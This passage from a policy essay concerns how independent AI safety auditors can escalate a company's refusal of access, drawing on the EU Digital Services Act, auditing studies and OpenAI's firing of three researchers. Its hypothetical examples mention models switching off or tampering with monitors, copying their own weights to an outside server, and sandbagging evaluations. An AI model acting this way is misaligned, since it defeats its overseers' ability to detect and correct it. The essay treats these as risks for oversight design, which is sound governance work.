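4. The coordinator decides within 15 days.
5. If the platform disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation, which the coordinator can decline. The two sides have 20 working days to choose an impartial mediator and begin. The mediation can last up to 40 working days, and the platform pays for it.
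6. If they don't reach an agreement, the coordinator's decision stands. Either side can go to court at any point.

The coordinator must also test the platform's reasons for refusing. If the platform says it doesn't have the data, the coordinator asks whether the platform has substantiated this and whether the problem is permanent. If the platform objects on security or confidentiality grounds, the coordinator considers whether the platform has substantiated the weakness it claims, how likely and serious the harm would be, and how far the conditions of access already reduce the danger. Commercial concerns don't automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions.

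These tests would work well for AI audits. A company that objected to sharing training transcripts would have to describe the harm, estimate how likely it was, and explain why having auditors read the transcripts in a locked room wouldn't prevent it. Citing intellectual property would not be enough by itself.

The coordinator can ask either side for more information and consult independent experts. If the platform doesn't answer, the coordinator still decides on time, using the information it has. A platform therefore can't win by staying silent, which is one of the easiest tactics in a private dispute.

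The procedure favors the platform in that only the platform can request mediation, and the researcher takes part only if the coordinator invites them. It is also slow. If both sides used all the time available, the researcher would wait about 33 weeks from the application to the end of mediation. The dispute alone could take 17 of those weeks, nearly three times as long as Transluce's first assessment.

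There is little experience yet by which to judge the Digital Services Act's process for giving researchers access to platform data. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, written by the Irish law firm Matheson after Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, issued guidance in February 2026, reports that the regulator had not yet sent a platform a request for data. It had reportedly rejected one application. *Data Access for Researchers under the Data Services Act*, a policy paper from Germany's Weizenbaum Institute, describes a more basic problem found in pilot studies, which is that researchers have to specify the data they want without knowing what a platform collects. Platforms must now publish catalogs of their data to help with this. The catalogs don't have to be complete, but researchers can request data that isn't listed.

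These rules already apply to ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Bruns (2026) explains in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT now includes search functions and that the Act has no separate category for AI services. Researchers can request several kinds of internal data from a designated service, including the results of tests on new features before launch. It is unclear whether they could get the training records of an unreleased model, because their research must concern risks from the designated service.

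Some safety auditors might not qualify for data access under Article 40 either. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025) warns applicants that they must be independent of commercial interests and that disclosing them isn't enough. Apollo could have trouble requesting ChatGPT's data this way because OpenAI pays it.

### Who should decide what

Who should decide depends on what the company and the auditor disagree about. If they disagree about which of several equally good ways to show a record, the company can reasonably choose, because the auditor loses nothing by reading a transcript in an office instead of at home. If they disagree about whether the company's reason for refusing access is genuine, an independent person should decide, preferably after reading the record under the same security rules as the company's staff.

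However, neither a company nor a coordinator can decide that a substitute is good enough to support the auditor's conclusion. The auditor has to sign the report and must be free to say that the substitute wasn't sufficient. This holds even if an independent person found the refusal justified, because a justified refusal leaves the same gap in the evidence as an unjustified one.

### What can replace direct access

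Charnock and colleagues borrow safeguards from other industries, including the supervised room, where an auditor can read records but not take them away. The auditor can usually check what is in the files but not whether the company has left out relevant ones. The auditor could reduce this problem by choosing files at random from a complete index, but would still have to trust that the index is complete.

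**Company-owned devices** make it harder to copy records, and the company can log what the auditor opens. But those logs also show the company which tests the auditor is running. The auditor may also be unable to use its own software, and a slow laptop can make a large search impossible. The EU's rules for researchers address the software and computing problems. A coordinator that requires a secure environment must get documentation that the environment has enough computing power for the research. The platform can't forbid standard analytical tools if that would hinder the research, unless the coordinator's request explicitly allows the restriction.

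Cleared staff are useful when the company objects to who would see the record. Hurel and colleagues recommend security screening for evaluators' staff. But colleagues without clearance can't check the work, so if one cleared person misreads a log, there may be nobody else at the auditor who can notice. Vetted researchers under Article 40 have a similar problem, since they can't show the data even to the reviewers of their papers.

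A company that objects to one auditor might accept a second auditor who reads the record and reports back. This works best with narrow questions, such as "Did any run reward the model for disabling a monitor?", because the second auditor can look up the answer. The answer to a broad question like "Did anything seem worrying?" depends on what that person finds worrying. The original auditor still can't verify the answers or notice something in the record that it hadn't thought to ask about.

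The weakest substitute is a **sworn attestation**, in which a named employee formally declares that something is true. It gives that person a reason to be careful, especially if lying would be a crime, but the auditor hasn't checked anything. It may be enough for a simple fact that an insider would know, such as whether the company kept logs before March. A judgment such as "our training data is safe" needs stronger evidence, because the employee could believe it and be wrong.

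### A request for a full training dataset

Suppose an AI company reports that its model scored well on a published test of honesty. The company says it removed all 2,000 test questions from the training data. If it missed some, the model may have memorized the answers, and the score would be poor evidence of honesty. To check, the auditor asks for the full training dataset of 10 billion documents.

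The company objects that its choice of sources is a trade secret and that the documents contain personal data. This is a reasonable objection to handing over a copy of the training data. Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as a high risk for both accidental exposure and "capability reconstruction", in which someone learns enough about how a company built its model to make a similar one. They adapt a set of access levels from Charnock and colleagues. The deepest level includes the full training data, while the middle level provides only a description of the data and the results of tests.

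The company could instead let the auditor search all 10 billion documents on a company computer and open only those that match a question. The auditor wouldn't see most of the sources or personal data. If nothing matched, the auditor could conclude that the files contained no exact or nearly exact copies of the questions, but it should state in its report that it couldn't rule out translations or heavily reworded versions.

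The auditor would also need to know that the company had used these files for training. The company could help by giving a third party a digital fingerprint of the dataset before training. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, so the auditor could recompute it and check that the two match. Without a fingerprint, the conclusion applies only to the files the company provided.

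Now suppose the company offers a random sample of 100,000 documents instead. This sounds generous, but if 2,000 documents in the full dataset each contain one test question, the expected number in the sample is:

100,000 × 2,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 0.02

The auditor would have about a 98% chance of finding none of them. If the sample contained none, the auditor could still say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 300,000 documents in the full dataset were affected. The same sample would be enough to check a claim that less than 1% of the documents came from private forums, because that claim is about a proportion and not about rare documents.

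The company might also offer a description of the filter it used to remove the questions. The auditor could test this filter by planting copies of the questions in ordinary documents and counting how many the filter caught. That would show how well the filter works, but not whether the company ran it on the whole dataset. If the company offered only a sworn statement from its head of data, the auditor could report the statement but would have to disclaim any opinion on whether the questions had been removed.

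Under Article 40's standard, the full search would be an acceptable alternative to handing over the dataset because it is sufficient for the purpose of the request. The sample and the sworn statement would be unacceptable, however good the company's reasons for withholding the dataset.

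## Whether auditors will use the route

An auditor that asked to search a whole training dataset and got only a small sample has good grounds to complain. But it may keep quiet, because the company it audits decides whether to invite it back.

A company can punish a complaint without breaking any term of its agreement. Suppose Transluce complained to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee this winter about a refusal of access. OpenAI could finish the first assessment and then never agree to terms for the second, which so far is only intended. It could also take longer to approve Transluce's staff, or offer its next model to another evaluator. OpenAI might have an innocent reason for any of these decisions, so Transluce couldn't show that its complaint was the cause.

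Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews. The proposal to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another could make this worse, because an evaluator would have no other frontier company to work for while the first company decides whether to renew.

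Fear of losing access doesn't stop every evaluator from complaining. SecureBio disclosed how little time it had with Astra, and Apollo objected publicly within weeks of starting its pilot. It's much harder to know how often evaluators have accepted a refusal and said nothing, since outsiders rarely hear about those cases.

### Future access and the AEF-1 standard

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, can't deal with the way the prospect of future access can influence current evaluations. He invents an evaluator, Andy, who is assessing his sister's company when she offers him a well-paid job there. Andy worries that he will lose the job and any later invitation if his report is less than glowing, so he writes a favorable one. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of Andy's conflicts of interest.

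He seems to be right, though the problem would be hard to address with any checklist. If the Forum added a question about whether the evaluator hopes to work with the company again, nearly all evaluators would have to answer yes, so the answer wouldn't help readers tell a compliant evaluator from a stubborn one. People involved in the Forum's project had pointed him to AEF-1 in response to an earlier post, but the Forum doesn't appear to have published a reply to his criticism of the standard itself.

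*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections between AI companies, their wealthy investors, the charities those investors fund, and the evaluators those charities support. Staff also move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of Guidelight, one of the groups the paper examines, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a charitable funder.

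Bak-Coleman doesn't show that any of these ties changed a finding, and he says his point is about the structure and whether the public can trust it. The ties could still affect what happens after a refusal, because an assessor who might want a job at OpenAI in two years has a personal reason to avoid a dispute with it now, even if their employer is willing to have one.

### What studies of other auditors found

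*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) claims that financial incentives "systematically bias findings" in company audits toward what management wants. It gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. One notorious failure can't establish how common the problem is, and the research is more mixed than the paper suggests.

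In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting decisions. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were on average 30% more likely to conclude that the accounting followed the rules than those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors had no real client to lose, which suggests that the bias doesn't require a threat or even a conscious decision to please anyone. But they also had no reputation at stake, and might have been more careful with real accounts.

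In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied auditors' real decisions about more than 1,100 American companies in financial distress. They found no significant association between how much an auditor earned from selling a client other services and how likely it was to warn that the client might not survive. Their explanation was that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations more than they wanted the fees.

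AI evaluators have less to fear from staying silent about a refusal than large accounting firms do. Those firms have many other clients, investors can sue them, and the PCAOB can punish them, while evaluators face little of this. An evaluator's reputation still gives it a reason to resist pressure to stay silent, because a nonprofit has little to offer if people think the company it evaluates controls it. But both studies were about money, and METR and Transluce take no fee from OpenAI and depend on it for access instead, so the findings may not apply well to them.

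### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's employees also have to decide whether it is safe to help an auditor. AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had fired three researchers. Other outlets identified them as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

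According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a technology news site claimed on September 1 that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

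Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him to help analyze the Hugging Face logs. He denies giving confidential information to the news site, and the three researchers deny sharing any with outsiders.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denies that the decisions were about raising safety concerns. OpenAI also told the Journal that it hadn't approved the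 use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI gave them a different impression when it fired them. Korbak wrote that someone told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He added that talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) also quotes him as believing that the real cause was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He says OpenAI had authorized him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it.

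Wang's case is less relevant to auditors. She says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She also says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem.

OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information it says the three researchers mishandled, and they say it never gave them a written explanation. The disappearing messages may have destroyed evidence that would have helped either side. OpenAI may also have found a real breach and been less forgiving because the researchers were outspoken. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but he accepts that a company can have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining a dismissal. The public evidence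 doesn't establish that OpenAI fired anyone for helping an auditor.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees. Engineers can't tell which conversations are safe if they don't know which one got Korbak fired. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an obvious stake in the dispute, and OpenAI says many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organizations. But frightened employees are unlikely to contradict the company in public. Constantin (2026) reported on October 31, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that 20 House Democrats had asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company.

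### Why auditors need help from employees

An auditor can be refused only the records it asks for, and it can ask only for records it knows or guesses exist. Suppose a monitor fails for a week in August and the engineers discuss it in a private chat channel. The auditor requests the year's official monitoring reports and receives all of them. An engineer could tell the auditor to ask for the chat as well, but if the engineer is too frightened, the auditor never asks and the company never has to refuse. The auditor's published list of refusals would then be empty, and readers might be reassured even though the auditor never saw the chat.

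Employees can also help an auditor judge the reason for a refusal. If a manager says that nobody can extract a set of logs, an engineer who extracted similar logs last month can correct the manager. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what is really happening.

In their open letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Apollo's agreement leaves OpenAI in control of these conversations, but Anthropic has given its staff broader permission. The Journal reported that Anthropic told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the internal designs of its models.

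A nervous employee would probably find Anthropic's rule easier to follow, because it permits sharing by default and names the exceptions. But one exception is for architectures, and the researchers OpenAI fired had been warning that new architectures could make models harder to monitor. An auditor investigating that danger at Anthropic might find that employees couldn't discuss its cause.

### Who has protection when they report

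OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, contractors and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". Apollo and Goodfire, which OpenAI pays, seem to qualify. METR and Transluce may also provide a service, even without a fee, but the policy doesn't mention outside assessors. Anyone it covers can report a concern to a public authority without warning OpenAI first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate against people who do this in good faith.

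The promise not to retaliate covers any adverse action taken because someone used their rights under the policy, including isolating them. An assessor could argue that this includes canceling its next assessment. But nearly all the policy's examples concern employment, and OpenAI could say that choosing a different evaluator was an ordinary business decision.

An assessor could also use OpenAI's internal channels. The company's policy counts gaps in testing and launch processes as safety concerns, and a missing record might be such a gap. OpenAI's compliance team reviews the concern and can pass it to the Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". The team aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but the policy sets no equivalent times for safety concerns.

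In the European Union, OpenAI's policy extends protection, where the law requires it, to contractors, suppliers and legal entities connected to the person reporting. California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover an outside auditor. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover independent contractors as well as current and former employees. An assessor employed by Apollo might still have to argue that they qualify, because only Apollo has a contract with OpenAI.

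| | Employees | Outside auditors | Who can receive a protected report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | All | Probably, if they provide services to OpenAI | OpenAI or a public authority |
| EU rules, as OpenAI's policy describes them | All | Contractors and suppliers | The company or an authority; the public in limited circumstances |
| California SB 53 | Those responsible for critical safety risks | Not covered | The attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company |
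| Proposed federal Act | Current and former | Independent contractors | Public authorities, Congress, or certain people inside the company |

None of these specifically protects an employee who tells an outside auditor which record to request. An engineer may have legal protection for reporting a hidden log to California's attorney general but not for mentioning it to Apollo. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against someone who helps another person raise a concern. That might cover the conversation with Apollo if Apollo counts as a service provider, but few engineers would want to risk their jobs on that interpretation.

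Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major foundation model developer offered comprehensive protection for third-party evaluation. It recommends a legal safe harbor for good-faith research, which could protect an evaluator from a lawsuit but wouldn't oblige a company to invite the evaluator back.

### Remedies for dependence and retaliation

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so a company that spent $40 billion would pay $20 million. Companies couldn't punish an assessor by withholding a fee or hire a more agreeable one.

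The best evidence for this approach comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Some plants chose and paid their own auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

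The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the pool alone. The auditors were measuring smoke and wastewater, which an inspector can measure again. An AI company could accept an assessor chosen by the fund and still withhold its training transcripts. Independent funding helps most when an auditor fears losing its fee, and it would help METR and Transluce less because they already work for OpenAI without a fee. If the fund relied partly on charitable donations, as Koivula and Tlaie suggest it could, it might reproduce some of the ties that Bak-Coleman criticizes.

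Having someone other than management appoint the auditor deals with access more directly. If a board committee or a regulator chose the next auditor, an annoyed executive couldn't make that choice. The committee would still share some of the company's interests, and a regulator might have few qualified candidates. Illinois's future audit law gives auditors a legal claim to access but has the developer hire them, so a developer could still replace an auditor who complained.

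Fixed terms would reduce the fear of losing a renewal. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to rotate after a set period. An auditor with a guaranteed two-year term that the company couldn't end early or renew would have less to lose by complaining in its sixth month. By contrast, Transluce has six weeks and hopes for eight more. With rotation, though, each new auditor has to learn the company's systems. The outgoing auditor may also still be reluctant to complain if it wants work later from the same company, or from a competitor that has heard the auditor is difficult.

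A rule could also require a company to publish its reason for ending an engagement, much as listed companies must disclose disputes with departing auditors. To be useful for AI audits, the rule would have to cover decisions not to renew, since a company can let a short pilot expire. It should also let the auditor publish its own account. OpenAI gave a public reason for dismissing the three researchers, but outsiders still can't tell whether it was the real one.

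Notification duties remove the auditor's choice about whether to report. If an auditor must report every significant refusal, a manager can't reasonably treat the report as disloyal, and an auditor who stayed silent in return for future work would be breaking the rule. The duty would need to apply to all auditors, because if Apollo accepted it in a contract and its competitors didn't, companies could choose the competitors.

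A determined company could still punish an auditor for obeying the rule. Koivula and Tlaie's proposal for a protected channel, with penalties for companies that retaliate, would help with this. The auditor could also avoid having anything to report by asking only for records it expected to get. To detect this, someone would have to compare the auditor's requests with what a thorough assessment needed, and would probably need to hear from the company's employees too.

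## How to design an escalation route

Even with a duty to report significant refusals, an auditor would still have to work out which refusals are significant, whom to tell and how long to wait first. The auditor and the company can best agree on these points before the work starts, when neither knows which records they will dispute.

An escalation route can borrow from all four views about who should be told. The table gives one possible set of rules and the view each rule mostly favors. The deadline is an example.

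| Design choice | Possible rule | View it favors |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a refusal | Anything less than the auditor asked for, or no answer by the deadline | Publication, because more goes on the record |
| Who may refuse | One named executive; the point of contact can only grant a request or pass it on | Private settlement, because management decides first |
| The reason | In writing, for each part of the request, with an alternative if there is one | The board, because directors can test a written reason |
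| The access log | Both sides keep a copy, which starts with the auditor's original proposal | Publication, because readers can see what the auditor gave up |
| The deadline | Two working days for each step | The board, because directors hear while they can still act |
| The trigger for the next step | The deadline passes, or the company refuses | The board and the regulator, because the auditor doesn't have to decide whether to complain |
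| If nobody decides | The auditor reports the claim as unverified, and a launch that relies on it waits | Publication and the board |

### From a request to a written reason

Silence should count as a refusal, because otherwise a company could win most disputes by not replying. The missing part of a partial answer should count too. If a company sends 40 of the 100 transcripts an auditor requested, the log should show the other 60 as refused, even if a manager means to send them next week. When they arrive, a new entry should record that. A refusal that the company later reversed does it very little harm by staying on record.

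The point of contact shouldn't have the power to refuse requests, because that employee risks more by sharing too much than by sharing too little. A contact who is unsure can pass the request to the executive, who is then named as the person who made the decision. Ideally this executive isn't also responsible for the launch date, though a small company may have nobody else to fill the role.

A written reason can be a single paragraph, but it must be more specific than "security". It should identify the records, the harm that access would cause, and who, if anyone, the company would allow to read them. It should also explain why the usual safeguards, such as a supervised room, wouldn't be enough. The executive should also consider another safeguard listed by Gomez and colleagues, a limit on how quickly someone can open records.

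Apollo's agreement with OpenAI already requires a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Apollo's staff also work on OpenAI's computers. If the only access log is on those computers, the company controls the evidence of its own refusals, so the auditor should keep a copy elsewhere. That copy can identify records by number instead of describing them. The log should also cover interviews. UA.News reports that Apollo can suggest employees it would like to speak with, so the log should include any suggestions that are rejected.

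### Three levels of refusal

Not every entry in the log needs a director's attention. A workable scheme could have three levels, and the auditor would decide which one applies.

| What the auditor concludes | Who hears about it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion would stand whatever the record contained | Readers of the final report, in summary | At the end |
| The record could change the conclusion | The board committee | As soon as the point of contact's deadline passes |
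| The refusal blocks a check required by law, or may conceal a serious danger | The regulator and the board committee | The same day |

To apply the lower boundary, the auditor can imagine the worst that the withheld record could plausibly show and ask whether the conclusion would still hold. Suppose an auditor is checking whether a company's monitors catch deceptive behavior. The conclusion would hold even if the company withheld the monitoring team's travel expenses. But without a list of the times when the monitors were off, the auditor can't say how much deception the monitors missed, and should report the refusal to the committee. The auditor should count several small refusals together if they affect the same claim.

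Offering an auditor a substitute for the requested access can cross this boundary as easily as refusing outright. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, gives the example of METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR had limited information about the model and warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that o3 could have deliberately performed badly to hide what it could do. An auditor in that position can publish test scores, but the missing access changes what readers can conclude from them.

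Most refusals that affect a conclusion should go no further than the committee, because directors can order the company to produce the record and regulators have few staff to spare. The upper boundary is for cases that directors shouldn't settle. One is a refusal that conflicts with a legal requirement, because directors can't excuse the company from it. The other is a refusal involving a model that may be dangerous, because the people at risk have no seat on the board and may not be able to wait two days.

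"May conceal a serious danger" needs a strict test, since any missing record *might* conceal one. The auditor should have specific evidence, not just an impression that managers are being evasive. For example, it might have a transcript of a model trying to copy its own weights to an outside server, while the company withholds the network logs from the next day.

Few refusals would currently qualify through the legal requirement, because hardly any law requires an independent AI safety audit yet. Most of those that qualify would do so through the danger test until Illinois's audits begin in 2028.

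The company can record its disagreement with the auditor's choice of level, but it shouldn't be able to delay the notice while they argue. Otherwise the company has another way to use up the auditor's time.

### Deadlines in a six-week engagement

A six-week engagement has 30 working days. Suppose a disputed request goes to the point of contact, then the executive, then the committee. If each has five working days to respond, the dispute can take 15 days, half the engagement. If each has two, it can take six days, a fifth of the engagement.

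Notifying the board at the same time as senior management saves one step. When the point of contact's time runs out, the request goes to the executive and the committee together, and both must answer by the same deadline. The longest dispute then takes 10 days instead of 15, or four instead of six. The table applies these illustrative figures to a request that the auditor makes at the end of day 10. The last column assumes that the auditor needs eight days to read the record and finish its report.

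| Route | Longest dispute | Final answer | Days left | Last useful day to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps in sequence, five days each | 15 days | Day 25 | 5 | Day 7 |
| Executive and committee together, five days a step | 10 days | Day 20 | 10 | Day 12 |
| Three steps in sequence, two days each | 6 days | Day 16 | 14 | Day 16 |
| Executive and committee together, two days a step | 4 days | Day 14 | 16 | Day 18 |

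Under the slowest route, the auditor has until day 7 to request every record that might lead to a dispute, and it probably won't know by then which records it needs. Under the fastest route, it has until day 18.

Shortening the steps saves more time than combining them. Combining them also helps, but only if the committee's deadline starts early. Copying the directors on an email saves no time if they don't read it until the executive has finished. The disadvantage of combining steps is that directors will sometimes hear about a dispute that the executive settles the next morning.

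Two days is short for part-time directors, though US securities law gives a listed company only one business day to tell the SEC about an auditor's report of illegality. The committee could let its chair decide urgent cases alone and review the decision later. The agreement could also add a day to the engagement for every day the company is late. That would remove the reward for stalling, but the auditor's staff may have other work, and extra days don't help if the company releases the model on schedule.

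### If nobody decides

If the committee hasn't replied by day 14, neither letting the refusal stand nor automatically giving the auditor the record is a sensible default. The company would benefit from its directors' silence if the refusal stood, while automatic access means one missed email could expose model weights or customers' conversations.

A better route lets the company withhold the record but stops it from relying on the unchecked claim. The auditor reports the claim as unverified, and the company can't cite the audit in support of it. If the company needs the claim to justify a launch, it can't launch until the committee makes a written decision.

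OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release, so it wouldn't need new powers for this. The release would be on hold by default only until the directors decided, so an auditor couldn't delay it indefinitely by asking for more evidence. The committee could approve the launch the same day, but its members would have to record that they did so without the evidence.

If the company uses the model only internally, the committee could instead suspend the use that the claim was meant to justify, such as letting the model edit its own monitoring code.

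### Published terms and a draft clause

Several published agreements and proposals contain useful parts of an escalation route. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Excluded records can still matter to the auditor's conclusion, so the auditor should log each exclusion and explain its effect.

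Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these publicly without revealing what they cover. The same right would be useful to auditors who are refused access.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. An escalation route would work poorly in the lowest tier unless Anthropic let evaluators publish the access log without its approval.

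OpenAI has a protocol headed "Oversight and dispute resolution" for its embedded assessors, and Transluce's clause names the people who hear a complaint. The AI Evaluator Forum wants direct contact with boards and a time limit on any redaction process. METR proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions. Brundage and colleagues recommend standardized terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for favorable auditors. Without standard terms, a company could hire whichever auditor agreed to drop the deadlines.

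A contract could combine these ideas with the levels and deadlines above. The wording is illustrative.

1. The Company will answer each access request in writing within two working days. If the Company sends only part of a record, or sends no answer, it has refused the rest.
2. The point of contact may grant a request or pass it on. Only the Named Executive may refuse, and must identify the records, the harm that access would cause, and any other way to check the same claim.
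3. If the point of contact has not granted a request in time, and the Auditor considers that the missing record could change its conclusion, the Auditor will notify the Named Executive and the Board Committee on the same day. Both will answer within two working days. The Committee's decision binds the Company.
4. If the Committee does not decide in time, the Auditor will report the claim as unverified. The Company will not launch a model in reliance on that claim until the Committee records a decision.
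5. The Auditor will notify the Named Regulator on the same day if a refusal blocks a check required by law, or if the Auditor has specific evidence that the record may conceal a serious danger.
6. No confidentiality term prevents the Auditor from giving that notice, or from publishing the date, general subject and effect of a refusal.

The binding decision in the third item would fill the main gap in Transluce's published terms.

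### An honest objection and a cover-up

Suppose an auditor is assessing whether a company's monitors catch tampering by its models. The auditor notices that weekly alerts during one training run rose from three to 60. At the end of day 10, it asks for all 900 transcripts from the week with 60 alerts. The point of contact isn't sure and passes the request on at the end of day 12, when the committee also gets its notice. On day 13 the executive refuses on security grounds, because some transcripts contain working methods for getting past the company's safety filters.

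First, suppose the objection is honest. Thirty transcripts contain such methods, and the executive's written reason lists them by number. The company hands over the other 870 that day and lets two of the auditor's staff read the 30 on site. They finish on day 15 and find that a faulty update to the monitor caused most of the alerts, and the committee has nothing left to decide. The dispute took an executive's afternoon and a few minutes of the directors' time, and the auditor has half its engagement left.

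Now suppose the transcripts show that the model learned to switch off the monitor, and the executive knows it. The executive gives the same reason but withholds all 900 transcripts and won't let anyone read them on site. The auditor can't yet tell this refusal from an honest one, but the committee can ask why two screened auditors are a greater risk than the engineers who already read these files. On day 14, it sends an expert, whom both sides chose before the work began, to look at the transcripts. The expert reports that the security objection applies to only 30 of them. The committee orders the company to hand over the rest, the auditor finds the tampering, and the company has to deal with it.

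A more careful executive would appear as cooperative as the honest company. If 12 transcripts show the tampering, the executive could delete them, hand over the other 888 and call the set complete. The log would then record full access, the company would miss no deadline, and nobody would notify the committee or the regulator. The route fails in this case because it depends on the auditor knowing that something is missing. The auditor might catch the deletion by comparing the files with an index made before the dispute, if the company kept one and hadn't altered it.

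The executive could also argue that the agreement doesn't cover that week of training. The auditor could still take the dispute to the committee, because the draft clause applies to every request. But directors may be reluctant to expand an agreement that the auditor signed.

According to thezvi, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired think the structure of its assessments makes it easy to hide things. They are in a dispute with the company, but the example shows how a company could hide things without anyone missing a deadline. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, and an auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and better deadlines won't make them so.

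The committee could also side with the dishonest executive, perhaps after a misleading briefing. The auditor would then publish the claim as unverified. Readers would know not to rely on it, but they wouldn't learn about the tampering.

### Overuse and strategic requests

Auditors have their own reasons to misuse an escalation route. An auditor might request far more access than it needs so that nobody can blame it for missing something. It might also collect refusals to look tough or to excuse a weak report. A company would be right to resent this, and directors would soon stop reading the escalation notices.

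Each request should name the claim it tests and explain why a smaller record wouldn't be enough. The company should be able to publish its reply beside the auditor's entry in the log. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors in an audit, and the same could apply to the log. If the committee's expert finds a request unnecessary, the log should include that finding. An auditor with many such findings against it would lose credibility with the log's readers.

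A cap on the number of notices would be simpler but easier to exploit. If an auditor could send the committee only five notices, a company could refuse five minor requests that together affected the conclusion, and then refuse the important one.

Auditors can also use publicity to pressure a company, as Mark Chen accused Apollo's Alex Meinke of doing. A fair remedy would be a brief quiet period in which neither side comments publicly until the committee's deadline has passed, which would take at most four working days under the fastest route. The auditor could then publish the entry from its log. An open-ended promise to stay quiet during negotiations would be much worse for the auditor, because the company could keep negotiating until the engagement ended.

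### Leaks to and from a regulator

A notice to a regulator should contain the request number, the dates, the claim, the company's reason and the auditor's evidence of danger, if any. The confidential records can stay with the company until the regulator asks for them. The Future of Life Institute expects the European Commission's detailed access rules to reduce the risk of long legal battles over what the Commission can demand.

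Even a short notice can reveal confidential information, such as the existence of an unannounced model. The auditor could refer to the model by a code that the company explains to the regulator separately. If the notice leaked, a competitor would learn only that an auditor and a company had disagreed about "Model 7".

### Companies with no independent board

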